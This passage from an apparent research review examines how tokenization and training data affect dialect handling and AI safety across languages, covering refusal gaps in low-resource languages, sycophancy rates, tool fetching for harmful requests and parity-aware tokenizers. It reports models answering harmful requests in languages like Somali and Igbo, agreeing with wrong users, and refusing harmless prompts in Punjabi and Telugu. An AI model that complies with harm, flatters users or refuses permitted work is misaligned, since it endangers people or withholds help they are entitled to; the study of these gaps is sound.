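Later in training, developers often use a reward model, which scores answers so that the language model can learn to produce better-scoring ones. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer to the SAE and AAVE versions of each question. Eight gave significantly different scores, but they didn't consistently favor one dialect. On average, the models favored SAE in programming and AAVE in logic and planning, and all the effects were small. When Yang scored tokens in isolation, those found only in dialect text, such as *wanna*, got higher scores than those found only in SAE. Training with these reward models is therefore unlikely to correct a gap the language model already has, and it might add new ones.

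### Training with different vocabularies

Training a separate model from scratch with each tokenizer avoids the main weakness of the letter experiment. In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) did this with small BERT models of 110 million parameters. They tested each model on tasks such as deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, using the original texts, versions with typing errors, and versions that MultiVALUE had converted into dialect. The table gives average scores for five vocabulary sizes, with the loss from the score on the original texts in parentheses.

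| Vocabulary entries | Original text | With typing errors | In dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 (6.9) | 76.6 (1.9) |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 (10.3) | 78.2 (1.9) |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 (13.3) | 79.7 (2.0) |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 (12.9) | 79.4 (1.8) |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 (14.0) | 79.6 (1.8) |

A vocabulary of 500 entries consists mostly of letters and very short pieces, so the model that used it learned all its English from small fragments. Its performance still dropped about as much on dialect as that of the model with 128,000 entries. This result, from models that were never trained with a conventional vocabulary, supports Yang's conclusion that the tokenizer is not the main cause.

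Typing errors, by contrast, reduced the performance of the model with the largest vocabulary twice as much as that of the model with the smallest. This fits the spelling tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, which suggested that the effect of an error depends on how much it changes the tokens.

MultiVALUE mostly changes grammar, as in "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", and leaves most words in standard spelling. The table may therefore understate how much the vocabulary matters for people who spell words as they pronounce them. The models are also far smaller than current ones, and each was trained only once.

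Wegmann and colleagues found that the best tokenizer settings depended on whether variation in dialect and spelling mattered to the task. A vocabulary of 32,000 entries did best when it was irrelevant, as in recognizing that two questions mean the same thing. Judging whether one person wrote two texts depends on such variation, and for tasks of this kind a vocabulary of 64,000 did best, apparently because the extra entries included more nonstandard forms. The forms included also depend on the source text, so a vocabulary built from Twitter posts has a single token for *lmao*, while one built from Wikipedia splits it into three.

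Pre-tokenization rules had the largest influence on both kinds of task. GPT-2's rules, which split *y'all* into *y*, an apostrophe and *all*, did best on the tasks that required ignoring variation. Llama 3's rules, which keep the apostrophe with *all*, did slightly better on the tasks that required noticing it.

Tokenizers that produced more tokens tended to do worse on tasks where variation was irrelevant (a correlation of −0.45) but better on tasks where it mattered (0.37). Splitting words into smaller pieces can help a model detect, for example, that a writer prefers *-in* to *-ing*. Most of these differences were small, but they suggest that choosing a tokenizer only to reduce the number of tokens could make a model worse at recognizing dialects.

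### Piedmontese and South Tyrolean German

Spelling varies more in Piedmontese, a regional language of northwestern Italy with fewer than a million speakers. Linguists class it as a separate language, but it uses the Latin alphabet and is closely related to Italian. In *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography*, Vico and Libovický (2026) asked volunteers to translate Italian sentences and spell them however felt natural. They collected 145 translations and tested whether seven models could identify the topics of the 75 that had topic labels. Five of the models are shown here.

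| Model | Tokens relative to Italian | Tokens relative to English | Accuracy in Italian | Accuracy in Piedmontese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.14 | 1.85 | 85% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.16 | 1.70 | 81% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.26 | 1.71 | 90% | 82% |
| Tower Plus 9B | 1.28 | 1.72 | 78% | 59% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 1.32 | 1.65 | 52% | 58% |

Piedmontese took 14% to 32% more tokens than Italian, a much larger gap than Yang found between AAVE and SAE. EuroLLM has the largest gap only because its tokenizer uses so few tokens for Italian. Relative to English, it uses fewer tokens for Piedmontese than any other model in the table, so the comparison with Italian can be misleading.

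The accuracy losses do not clearly follow the token counts. Tower Plus and Gemini have nearly the same premium, but Tower Plus lost 19 points and Gemini lost 8. With so few sentences, each score has a standard error of about three to six points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect of splitting.

Vico and Libovický built two tokenizers from equal numbers of English, Italian, French and Piedmontese samples, but Piedmontese still took 32% more tokens than Italian with one and 37% more with the other. The Piedmontese samples came from Wikipedia, which mostly follows a standard spelling, while the volunteers often used their own spellings. When a word has several spellings, each is rarer and less likely to become a single token.

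The models understood Piedmontese much better than they wrote it. Their translations into Piedmontese were less similar to the volunteers' versions than the original Italian sentences were, on a measure that counts matching letters and words. This measure penalizes correct translations that use a different spelling, so the models may write Piedmontese better than their scores suggest.

Some researchers who study other dialects put more blame on the tokenizer. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) discuss the German dialects of South Tyrol, which about 300,000 people use every day. They argue that models do worse when words are split into fragments that mean little on their own. They cite Blaschke and colleagues (2023), who found that the share of words a tokenizer splits strongly predicts how well a model transfers what it has learned to a closely related variety.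 This correlation has the same weakness as those between languages, because spellings far from the standard are both rarer and more heavily split.

Platzgummer and colleagues also describe a remedy that does not change the tokenizer. In 2022, Aepli and Sennrich proposed adding random letter changes to standard-language training text so that models learn to handle varied spelling. Dialect text would take as many tokens as before, but the model would have trained on more words split into unfamiliar pieces.

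## Refusal and other safety behaviour across languages

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and they usually train and test this in English first. The same model may then refuse a request in English but not in Somali or Khmer. The refusal gap is the difference between languages in how often a model declines the same harmful request. If splitting words into many tokens causes the gap, it should be widest in the most heavily split languages, and if scarce data causes it, in the languages the model was trained on least.

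### How large the gap is

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three open models 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages. They classed languages that make up more than 1% of Common Crawl as high-resource and those that make up less than 0.1% as low-resource. The low-resource languages were Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

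| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| **Average** | **87.9%** | **43.9%** |

In the seven languages between these groups, such as Arabic and Hindi, the average was 78.9%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful from harmless requests. GPT-4o mini, which classified the responses, agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of 600 examples. It tended to overcount refusals, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

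AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere found a smaller gap when they tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that one model gave safe and relevant responses 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Every language was within about 10% to 15% of English.

The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference between these results. The joint test included well-resourced languages such as French, Japanese and Mandarin, and only Swahili from the low-resource group above. Some of its prompts were also harmless, so a model could answer them acceptably without refusing. On requests involving private information, English had a safety score about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. Heavy splitting can't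 explain this weakness. Each reported result comes from a single run, and most languages had few reviewers, so small differences may be due to chance.

The gap is much smaller in some recent commercial models. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful and harmless requests in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it handled the risk, and separately on the quality of its language.

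| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna may have benefited from being judged by a related model. Even so, the 2.1-point gap suggests that uneven tokenization need not produce a large difference in safety, since OpenAI's tokenizer probably still uses more than twice as many tokens for Yoruba as for English.

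### What models do instead of refusing

A response may neither refuse a harmful request nor help with it. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali and sorted the responses into refusals, substantive help and unclear output, such as text in the wrong language or on another subject.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Helped in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
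|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Aya's refusal gap was 78 percentage points, yet it helped with only 4 harmful requests in Somali, compared with 17 in English. Of the 30 Somali responses that counted as help, only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and Gemma wrote all nine. The models also struggled with 50 harmless Somali requests, with Llama staying on topic in 6% of its answers and Qwen in none.

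Aziz and colleagues tested three of the same models but counted only whether each response was a refusal. Many of the responses counted in their 43.9% figure may therefore have been useless rather than harmful. Azime and colleagues describe the same problem in African languages and call it "incidental non-assistance". Such non-assistance makes a model less dangerous for now, but the protection could disappear if the model learns the language better without learning to refuse in it.

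Studying a decision that requires no writing avoids some of this difficulty. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examines whether models fetch a web page in response to a harmful request. The researchers gave ten models the same 296 requests in seven languages, always with the same English page. The models fetched it for 46.9% of requests in English and for an average of 67.4% in the other languages.

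The reasons seem to differ between weak and strong models. When Nawal and colleagues asked four small open models to write English summaries of the requests, the models identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Four commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified 73.5% of the Igbo goals. Yet they fetched the page for 73.3% of harmful requests in Igbo, compared with 39.1% in English. They fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so they were not simply using the tool more often in Igbo.

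How well a model understood the language also affected how it responded after fetching the page. In the four lower-resource languages (Haitian Creole, Igbo, Lao and Swahili), the commercial models gave harmful answers more often than in English (60.7% compared with 46.5%), while the small models gave them less often (52.7% compared with 64.3%). The small models did not refuse more often in these languages, but their unusable answers rose from an estimated 8.2% to 22.0%. A test that counts only harmful answers could therefore make a small model look safer in the languages it understands worst.

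### Languages in which models refuse more

Some models refuse too many harmless prompts in languages with less training text. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, such as a question about the capital of the Indian state of Kerala. Refusals were especially common in Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, the most extreme case, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% of those in Telugu.

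Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report that a model's responses to the same prompt received the same safety label in every language only 12.8% of the time. The figure can be this low even if changing the language usually leaves the label unchanged. If each of the 12 translations independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time.

Odia is one of the most heavily split languages, so tokenization is an obvious possible cause. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 5,000 prompts for "unknown" tokens and found none, but they used the tokenizers of IndicBERT and XLM-R, which were not among the ten models they tested. Those tokenizers averaged 1.3 and 1.5 tokens per word on the prompts, far fewer than Qwen2.5 uses for Nepali, one of the 12 languages. A lack of unknown tokens also doesn't show how finely words are split. The check makes missing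 characters an unlikely cause but leaves open whether heavy splitting contributed.

Extra refusals also occur with medical questions, though rarely. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions with translations reviewed by medical experts, GPT-4o refused six of 400 open-ended questions in Swahili (1.5%) and eight of 400 in Zulu (2.0%), but none in English. GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any of the three languages. Poor answers were much more common than refusals. Across ten models, 59.7% of Zulu answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 10.3% of English ones.

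Models refuse more harmless questions in these languages, which would not happen if splitting only weakened refusal. Splitting or too little training could make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which could lead it both to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. In Somali, Aya 23 refused 5% of the harmful requests and 34% of the harmless ones.

### Agreement with users

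The most direct claim that tokenization affects safety is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models in 38 languages on topics ranging from diet to illegal activities. They paired each prompt with two prepared answers, one that agreed with the user and one that did not, and scored each model by how often it gave the agreeing answer a higher average probability per token.

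The table shows these rates for three groups of languages. The last group is Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the data developers commonly use to teach models to follow instructions.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
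| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |

Shah and colleagues report that higher fertility correlated strongly with more sycophancy in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, agreed with users about as often in low-resource languages, many of them Indian, as in high-resource ones, but both did much worse in the last group. They attribute the similar rates to tokenizers built to handle Indian scripts efficiently, and call this "causal evidence" that safety depends on vocabulary.

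The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the languages these models handle well also had more training data. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues credit specialized multilingual training and call training data coverage the decisive variable. They did not change a tokenizer while keeping the training the same, so they cannot separate the tokenizer's effect from that of training.

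Shah and colleagues measure fertility as tokens per string between spaces, which inflates the figures for languages written without spaces between words. Khmer, Lao and Burmese are three such languages, and they are among the five in the group with the most sycophancy, so the inflation could strengthen the correlation. The figures for Chinese, Japanese and Thai are also inflated, but these languages belong to the high-resource group, so they would weaken it.

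Many of the rates in the last column are also close to 50%, the rate expected if a model chose between the answers at random. Mistral's rise from 28.0% to 57.2% could largely mean that it stopped distinguishing the answers, rather than that it became more inclined to agree with users. The increase was about the same for harmless and dangerous topics, which fits this explanation. But random choice doesn't explain why several models agreed with users more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

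Averaging log-probability per token can also, by itself, create a link between the results and how finely the text is split into tokens. Suppose a model gives the agreeing answer a total log-probability of −24 and the disagreeing answer −20, in both English and another language. The disagreeing answer is more probable in both languages, but the per-token averages depend on how many tokens each answer takes.

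| Answer | Total | English tokens | English average | Other language's tokens | Other language's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | −24 | 10 | −2.4 | 30 | −0.8 |
| Disagreeing | −20 | 10 | −2.0 | 20 | −1.0 |

The model would count as disagreeing in English and agreeing in the other language, although it rates the answers identically. Such errors could occur in either direction, but they may favor agreement. In one of the study's examples, a user prefers "strict authoritarian governments" to "messy democracies", and the agreeing answer repeats both phrases. Once a model has seen the first piece of a repeated word, the remaining pieces are easy to predict. A language whose words are split into more pieces has more of these easy ones, which would raise the agreeing answer's average. Scoring the same answers by total probability, or per byte, would show how much of the result depends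 on using the average.

### Scripts, bytes and amount of text

Nawal and colleagues looked for a link between language encoding and the decision to fetch a page. The table compares the increase in fetching for harmful requests with the amount of text in mC4, a large collection of web pages.

| Language | Script | Text in mC4 (billions of tokens) | Increase over English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
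| Chinese | Chinese | 39 | 7.0 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 24 | 11.0 |
| Swahili | Latin | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| Haitian Creole | Latin | 0.2 | 30.2 |
| Lao | Lao | 0.1 | 28.3 |
| Igbo | Latin | 0.09 | 27.5 |

Bytes per character did not predict how often models fetched the page (correlation −0.16). With only seven languages including English, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. Bytes per character is also a poor substitute for token counts. Igbo averages 1.14 bytes per character, but a tokenizer with few Igbo entries could still cut its words into many pieces.

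The amount of text predicts the increase better, with a rank correlation of −0.86 when English is included with an increase of zero. Haitian Creole and Lao have similar amounts of text and similar increases but very different scripts. Tokenizers probably split Lao more, since its characters take three bytes each, yet its increase is slightly smaller. This favors scarce data as the explanation, although Nawal and colleagues did not report token counts for either language.

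They also rewrote the Hindi and Chinese requests in Latin letters and tested the four commercial models again. The gap with English grew to more than 30 points in both languages, so non-Latin characters do not cause it. The result is weaker evidence about splitting, because Latin letters do not necessarily reduce the number of tokens. ITRANS, the scheme used for Hindi, increased the token count on Gnani.AI's tokenizer. Text in these schemes is also less familiar to models than text in the usual script, so either view could explain the wider gap.

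Translating the requests into English before they reach the model reduces both splitting and unfamiliarity. The table shows how often the four commercial models fetched the page for harmful requests after translation. For requests originally in English, the rate was 39.1%.

| Original language | Request left as it was | Request translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Swahili | 55.0% | 42.7% |
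| Chinese | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| Hindi | 43.4% | 42.1% |

Translating requests into English removed about two-thirds of the gap for Igbo and three-quarters for Swahili, but hardly changed the small gaps for Chinese and Hindi. Translation might work as a safeguard in the languages with the largest gaps, though the model would still fetch the page for many harmful requests. These results cannot show whether tokenization or the model's knowledge of each language matters more, because English is both the language that tokenizers split least and the one models know best. Some of the remaining gap may come from translations that make a request sound less harmful.

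### A weaker signal of harm

Models often register that a request is harmful even when they do not refuse it. Aziz and colleagues measured this by recording the model's internal numbers at the last token of each request, in a layer partway through the model. They averaged these numbers over harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction pointing from harmless to harmful:

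direction = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of the difference

harmfulness score = the request's internal numbers · direction

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, so a higher score means the request looks more like the harmful ones. The same direction also separated harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages. In most of them, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% by guessing. However, harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource languages.

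A model can separate the two kinds of request almost perfectly and still rarely refuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that it refuses any request that scores above 4.

| Requests | Scores in a high-resource language | Scores in a low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Four harmful | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 3, 5 |
| Four harmless | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −2, −1, 0, 1 |

In both languages, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. But the model refuses all four harmful requests in the first language and only one in the second. A threshold of 1.5 for the second language would correct this without teaching the model anything new about harm.

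The real models behaved somewhat like this. Aziz and colleagues set a separate threshold for each low-resource language, and often needed only one or two harmful examples and as many harmless ones to make classification more accurate. Strengthening the signal inside the model restored many refusals, but low-resource languages needed a larger increase. The models still answered some harmful requests, so a weak signal is not the whole explanation.

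They then built a safeguard that classifies each request and adjusts the signal accordingly, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. Without it, refusal rates in low-resource languages were 43.9% for harmful requests and 9.8% for harmless ones, a gap of about 34 points. With it, the gap was 54.5 points. The safeguard did not change the models' weights or tokenizers.

These results count against the idea that splitting destroys the meaning a model needs to recognize harm, since Amharic and Burmese are heavily split and the harmfulness signal was still there. Splitting could still weaken the meaning that reaches later layers, because models reassemble split words in their early layers and may do so imperfectly. Aziz and colleagues did not compare harmfulness scores with token counts. A direct test would compare requests within one language that are matched for meaning and familiarity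 but split into different numbers of tokens.

The models had learned enough of these languages to separate most harmful requests from harmless ones, so a general lack of knowledge can't account for all the missing refusals. Safety training that rarely included these languages may not have taught the models to refuse the requests they could identify as harmful. GPT-4.1 seems to have a similar problem. When Nawal and colleagues asked it to classify requests, it labeled 98.6% of the harmful Swahili requests and 99.7% of the harmful English ones as harmful. Yet it fetched the page for 70.3% of the Swahili requests and 46.3% of the English ones.

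Wolf and colleagues report that changing only how a text is split into tokens can make a model less likely to refuse, and that training the model to respond consistently however the text is split reduces this effect. As with other artificial splits, the size of the effect may not carry over to text split in the usual way.

More safety training can improve results without a new tokenizer. Azime and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on harmful and harmless requests paired with suitable responses in African languages. Its F1 score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones in those languages, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms, rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. Its responses also shifted from unusable text toward proper refusals. The training also exposed the model to more text in these languages, so some of the improvement may come from better language skills.

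## The case for fairer subword vocabularies

Extra tokens make a model slower and more expensive to use, whatever their effect on accuracy or safety, and a different vocabulary can directly reduce their number. Researchers who favor this remedy propose dividing the vocabulary more evenly among languages. They want to keep learned tokens because a model needs much less computation to handle a common word in one step than to spell it out.

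### Helping the worst-served language first

Ordinary BPE joins the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in the whole sample, so few merges come from languages with little text. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) changed this rule in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*. Before each merge, their program counts the tokens in each language's translation of the same sentences. It picks the language with the most tokens, finds the most frequent pair in that language's text alone, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. It then applies the merge to every language, since others may contain the same pair. The finished tokenizer splits new text by the same procedure as an ordinary BPE tokenizer.

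The toy corpus of 100 English and 10 Dutch words shows the difference. The ten Dutch words and their English translations serve as the translated sentences, and each set has 32 letters in total. When the two languages are tied, English goes first.

| Merge | Language helped | Pair joined | English tokens | Dutch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | English | s + u | 27 | 32 |
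| 2 | Dutch | z + o | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | English | su + n | 22 | 27 |
| 4 | Dutch | zo + n | 22 | 22 |
| 5 | English | d + a | 19 | 19 |
| 6 | English | da + y | 16 | 19 |
| 7 | Dutch | da + g | 16 | 16 |

The second merge is *z* + *o*, which occurs 5 times, rather than *su* + *n*, which occurs 50 times, because Dutch is behind and only Dutch pairs are considered. The fifth merge helps both languages because *day* and *dag* both start with *da*.

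With seven merges, ordinary BPE encoded the English text in 10 tokens and the Dutch in 27, a token premium of 2.7. Here the premium is 1, but English needs more tokens than before because *milk* is now four tokens instead of one. The total falls from 37 tokens to 32 on equal amounts of text in each language, but rises from 127 to 176 on the toy corpus, which is mostly English.

Foroutan and colleagues built tokenizers with 128,000 entries for 30 languages and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. The coefficient was 0.064 with ordinary BPE and 0.007 with their fairer version, so the average difference between two languages shrank from about 13% of the mean token count to 1.4%. The ordinary tokenizer was already fairly even, partly because its sample gave smaller languages more than their natural share.

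The average sentence took about 36 tokens with either method, with every language weighted equally, as in the toy example. If the average stays the same while the differences shrink, the languages that needed the fewest tokens must now need more, so a provider with mostly English traffic could end up processing more tokens in total.

The method needs text labeled by language and a small number of translated sentences. With 100 sentences per language instead of 997, the Gini coefficient was still only 0.014. A version that uses preset targets instead of translations was less even, with a coefficient of 0.040.

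The program can also get stuck on one language. If pre-tokenization cuts a language into many chunks, as the letters-only rule does to Tamil, that language could stay last however many merges it receives. One version prevents this by limiting how often the program can pick the same language, so that with 30 languages, none can take more than about one merge in 15.

### Even token counts and model quality

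To test whether fairer tokenizers harm models, Foroutan and colleagues trained three models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One used ordinary BPE, and the other two used compromise tokenizers that make the first half of their merges as BPE does. On 12 tests covering 22 languages, the simpler compromise scored higher than BPE in 14 languages and lower in six, but most differences were within the margin of error.

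That is only mildly reassuring, because many scores were close to chance. In Bengali, the three models scored between 23.5% and 25.0%, and guessing would score 25%. The researchers also did not train a model with the fully parity-aware tokenizer, which had the most even token counts.

Meister and colleagues trained such a model in their comparison of 54 tokenizers. It predicted text less well than a model using ordinary BPE, by an average of 0.020 bits per byte, which is far more than chance variation. In a separate pair of models, a compromise version did 0.008 bits per byte better than the full one. Bits per byte can reveal differences that don't show up on tests where models score near chance, so this result probably deserves more weight. Clara Meister was a lead author of both studies, so the result doesn't come from rival researchers.

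Foroutan and colleagues, however, found that ordinary BPE left a few languages with notably worse predictions than the rest, and that parity-aware BPE removed most of this gap without making the average clearly worse. The two studies used different languages and amounts of text, which may explain their different results.

### Larger vocabularies

A larger vocabulary leaves more room for every language, but size alone does not make a tokenizer fair. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* found that languages need different vocabulary sizes to reach similar token counts. For each language, the researchers fitted a curve to token counts at several vocabulary sizes, used it to estimate the size that would reach a common target, and trained a new tokenizer of that size. Token counts varied less between languages, with a variance about 85% lower than when every language had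 the same vocabulary size. The researchers did not train language models, so the study cannot show whether the new tokenizers improve a model's predictions.

The number of languages sharing a vocabulary also matters. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (Signe, Pilchen et al., 2026) compared shared tokenizers with 24,000-entry tokenizers each built for a single language. Gemma 3's tokenizer, with about 262,000 entries, used 73% more tokens than the single-language tokenizer for Greek and 54% more for Finnish. An ordinary BPE tokenizer with 256,000 entries, built for only 21 European languages, came within 4% of the single-language token counts for both.

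Each entry has a cost, because a model stores one row of numbers to read a token and often a second row to predict it:

parameters for the vocabulary = 2 × entries × numbers per row

In a model with 3,072 numbers per vocabulary row and 2.5 billion parameters outside the vocabulary, a vocabulary of 256,000 entries adds 1.57 billion parameters, and one of 24,000 adds 0.15 billion. Switching to the smaller vocabulary would remove 35% of the model's parameters. In a model with 30 billion parameters, it would remove only about 10%.

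A large vocabulary also slows prediction, since the model has to score every entry at each step. The table shows how long models would take to process the same text, relative to a model with a single-language tokenizer. Telugu is a major language of southern India.

| Tokenizer | English, 0.5 billion parameters | Telugu, 0.5 billion | English, 30 billion | Telugu, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
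| Qwen3 (152,000 entries) | 1.24 | 8.18 | 1.00 | 6.56 |
| Gemma 3 (262,000) | 1.49 | 2.46 | 1.05 | 1.73 |
| Balanced, 21 languages (387,000) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Signe and colleagues' balanced tokenizer slows English by more than half in the small model but by only 7% in the large one. For Telugu, it is faster than the other tokenizers at both sizes, because processing fewer tokens saves more time than the larger vocabulary adds. Memory and speed are therefore good reasons to limit the vocabulary of a model that runs on a phone, but much weaker ones for a frontier model.

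### Starting from something other than bytes

A larger vocabulary must still use some of its merges to rebuild letters that UTF-8 stores as several bytes. In 2025, Sander Land and Catherine Arnett proposed a script-based encoding that gives every Unicode character the same number of starting units, so a Devanagari letter begins merging with as many units as a Latin one.

This removes only one source of inequality. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* points out that some languages need more characters than others to express the same content. Most merges would also still go to languages with more text. The encoding also makes tokenizers harder to work with. Meister and colleagues needed separate software to build their three script-based tokenizers, and could not calculate one of their two main scores for the resulting models.

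Another design, MYTE, gives short codes to meaningful parts of words. This makes the length of encoded text considerably more even across languages, but MYTE first needs a dictionary of those parts.

### A separate tokenizer for each language

If each language had its own tokenizer, none could crowd out another, but the tokenizers are difficult to combine in one model. BPE applies merges in a fixed order, so appending a Finnish merge list to an English one does not work. In an example from Signe and colleagues, English merges such as *e* + *m* apply first to the Finnish word *aikaisemmin* ("earlier") and break it up so that the Finnish merges cannot form the full token.

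They solve this by building the lists one after another. The program first learns 24,000 entries for one language, then uses them to split text in the next language. At each step, it compares the most frequent existing token in that text with the most frequent pair of tokens. If the token is at least as frequent, the program reuses it in the new language's list. Otherwise, it joins the pair and adds the result to both the new language's list and the overall one. A user who needs only Finnish can then load just the Finnish list.

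Every such list came within 4% of an independently built single-language tokenizer, even for Nepali, Sinhala, Somali, Swahili and Telugu. This greatly reduces the worst gaps between languages. For Sinhala, the list needed as many tokens as the single-language tokenizer, while Llama 3's tokenizer needed 6.7 times as many. Token premiums remain unequal, because single-language tokenizers of the same size also need different numbers of tokens for the same content.

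Signe and colleagues first trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model using these lists, with only one language's tokens available at a time. It did well within each language but could hardly translate, often mixing the two languages or staying in English. Its score for English to Bulgarian was 1.0, against 26.1 for a model with an ordinary shared tokenizer. When they made the tokens of two other languages available in about half of the training batches, the score rose to 27.1. On multiple-choice tests, the new model scored 38.9% in Bulgarian and 52.5% in English, and the ordinary one scored 37.3% and 52.9%.

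The modular model was about as good as the ordinary one and used fewer computing resources to run. That result covers only European languages with a fair amount of text. Signe and colleagues also tried training models on the lower-resource languages, but the results were too noisy to interpret. The modular model also requires the user or a language detector to identify the languages in advance.

Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) also report gains in quality with *MoTo* (Mixture of Tokenizers). It has 21 small tokenizers of 8,000 entries each, with pre-tokenization rules to suit each language. For example, the French tokenizer can keep *l'école* ("the school") whole, while rules written for English cut it at the apostrophe. Because the languages share many tokens, the combined vocabulary has 119,716 entries instead of 168,000. Llama 3's vocabulary is slightly larger than this combined one.

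The MoTo model and a comparison model that used Llama 3's tokenizer each had about a billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English. The MoTo model scored higher in 18 of the 21 languages and about the same in English, even though it had only 8,000 vocabulary entries for English. Gains were largest in languages such as Farsi, Chinese, Japanese, Turkish and Vietnamese.

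Separate tokenizers may not explain all of the gain. Ordinary BPE tokenizers built from text in the same 21 languages also outperformed Llama 3's tokenizer in most of those languages, so part of the gain comes from matching the tokenizer to the training text. The MoTo model may also have benefited from training on more text in the same number of tokens, as Altıntaş and Raffel suggest for English. They trained only one model per tokenizer, so they could not measure chance variation between training runs.

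MoTo also depends on sending each text to the right tokenizer. In a smaller experiment where models added numbers written out in words, choosing tokenizers at random erased MoTo's advantage over a byte-level model. Messages that mix languages are an obvious problem, because MoTo assigns one tokenizer to a whole text. Altıntaş and Raffel have not yet tested models trained to follow instructions.

### Adding tokens to a finished model

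Most developers start from a model that someone else has trained, so they cannot choose its original tokenizer, but they can add entries for their own language. Appending new words to the vocabulary can fail, as with *aikaisemmin*, because the old merges may prevent the new tokens from forming. A better method, which Signe and colleagues credit to Purason and colleagues (2026), is to resume BPE training on text in the new language, so that every new merge builds on pieces the tokenizer already produces.

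Each new token also needs a row of numbers, called its embedding, before the model can use it. Random numbers would make the token meaningless at first. A common alternative is to average the embeddings of the pieces it replaces:

embedding of *mötet* = (embedding of *mö* + embedding of *tet*) ÷ 2

If the two pieces had the embeddings (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.0), the new token would start at (0.4, 0.4). Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The average is only a starting point, because the embedding of *tet* also reflects the many other words that end with it. Other methods use the embeddings of existing tokens with similar meanings. Either way, the developer then trains the model further so that it learns what the new tokens mean and when to predict them.

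The added tokens make text in the new language cheaper and faster to process. They do not by themselves make the model understand the language better, because the model also needs enough text to learn the new tokens.

### When a larger share made predictions worse

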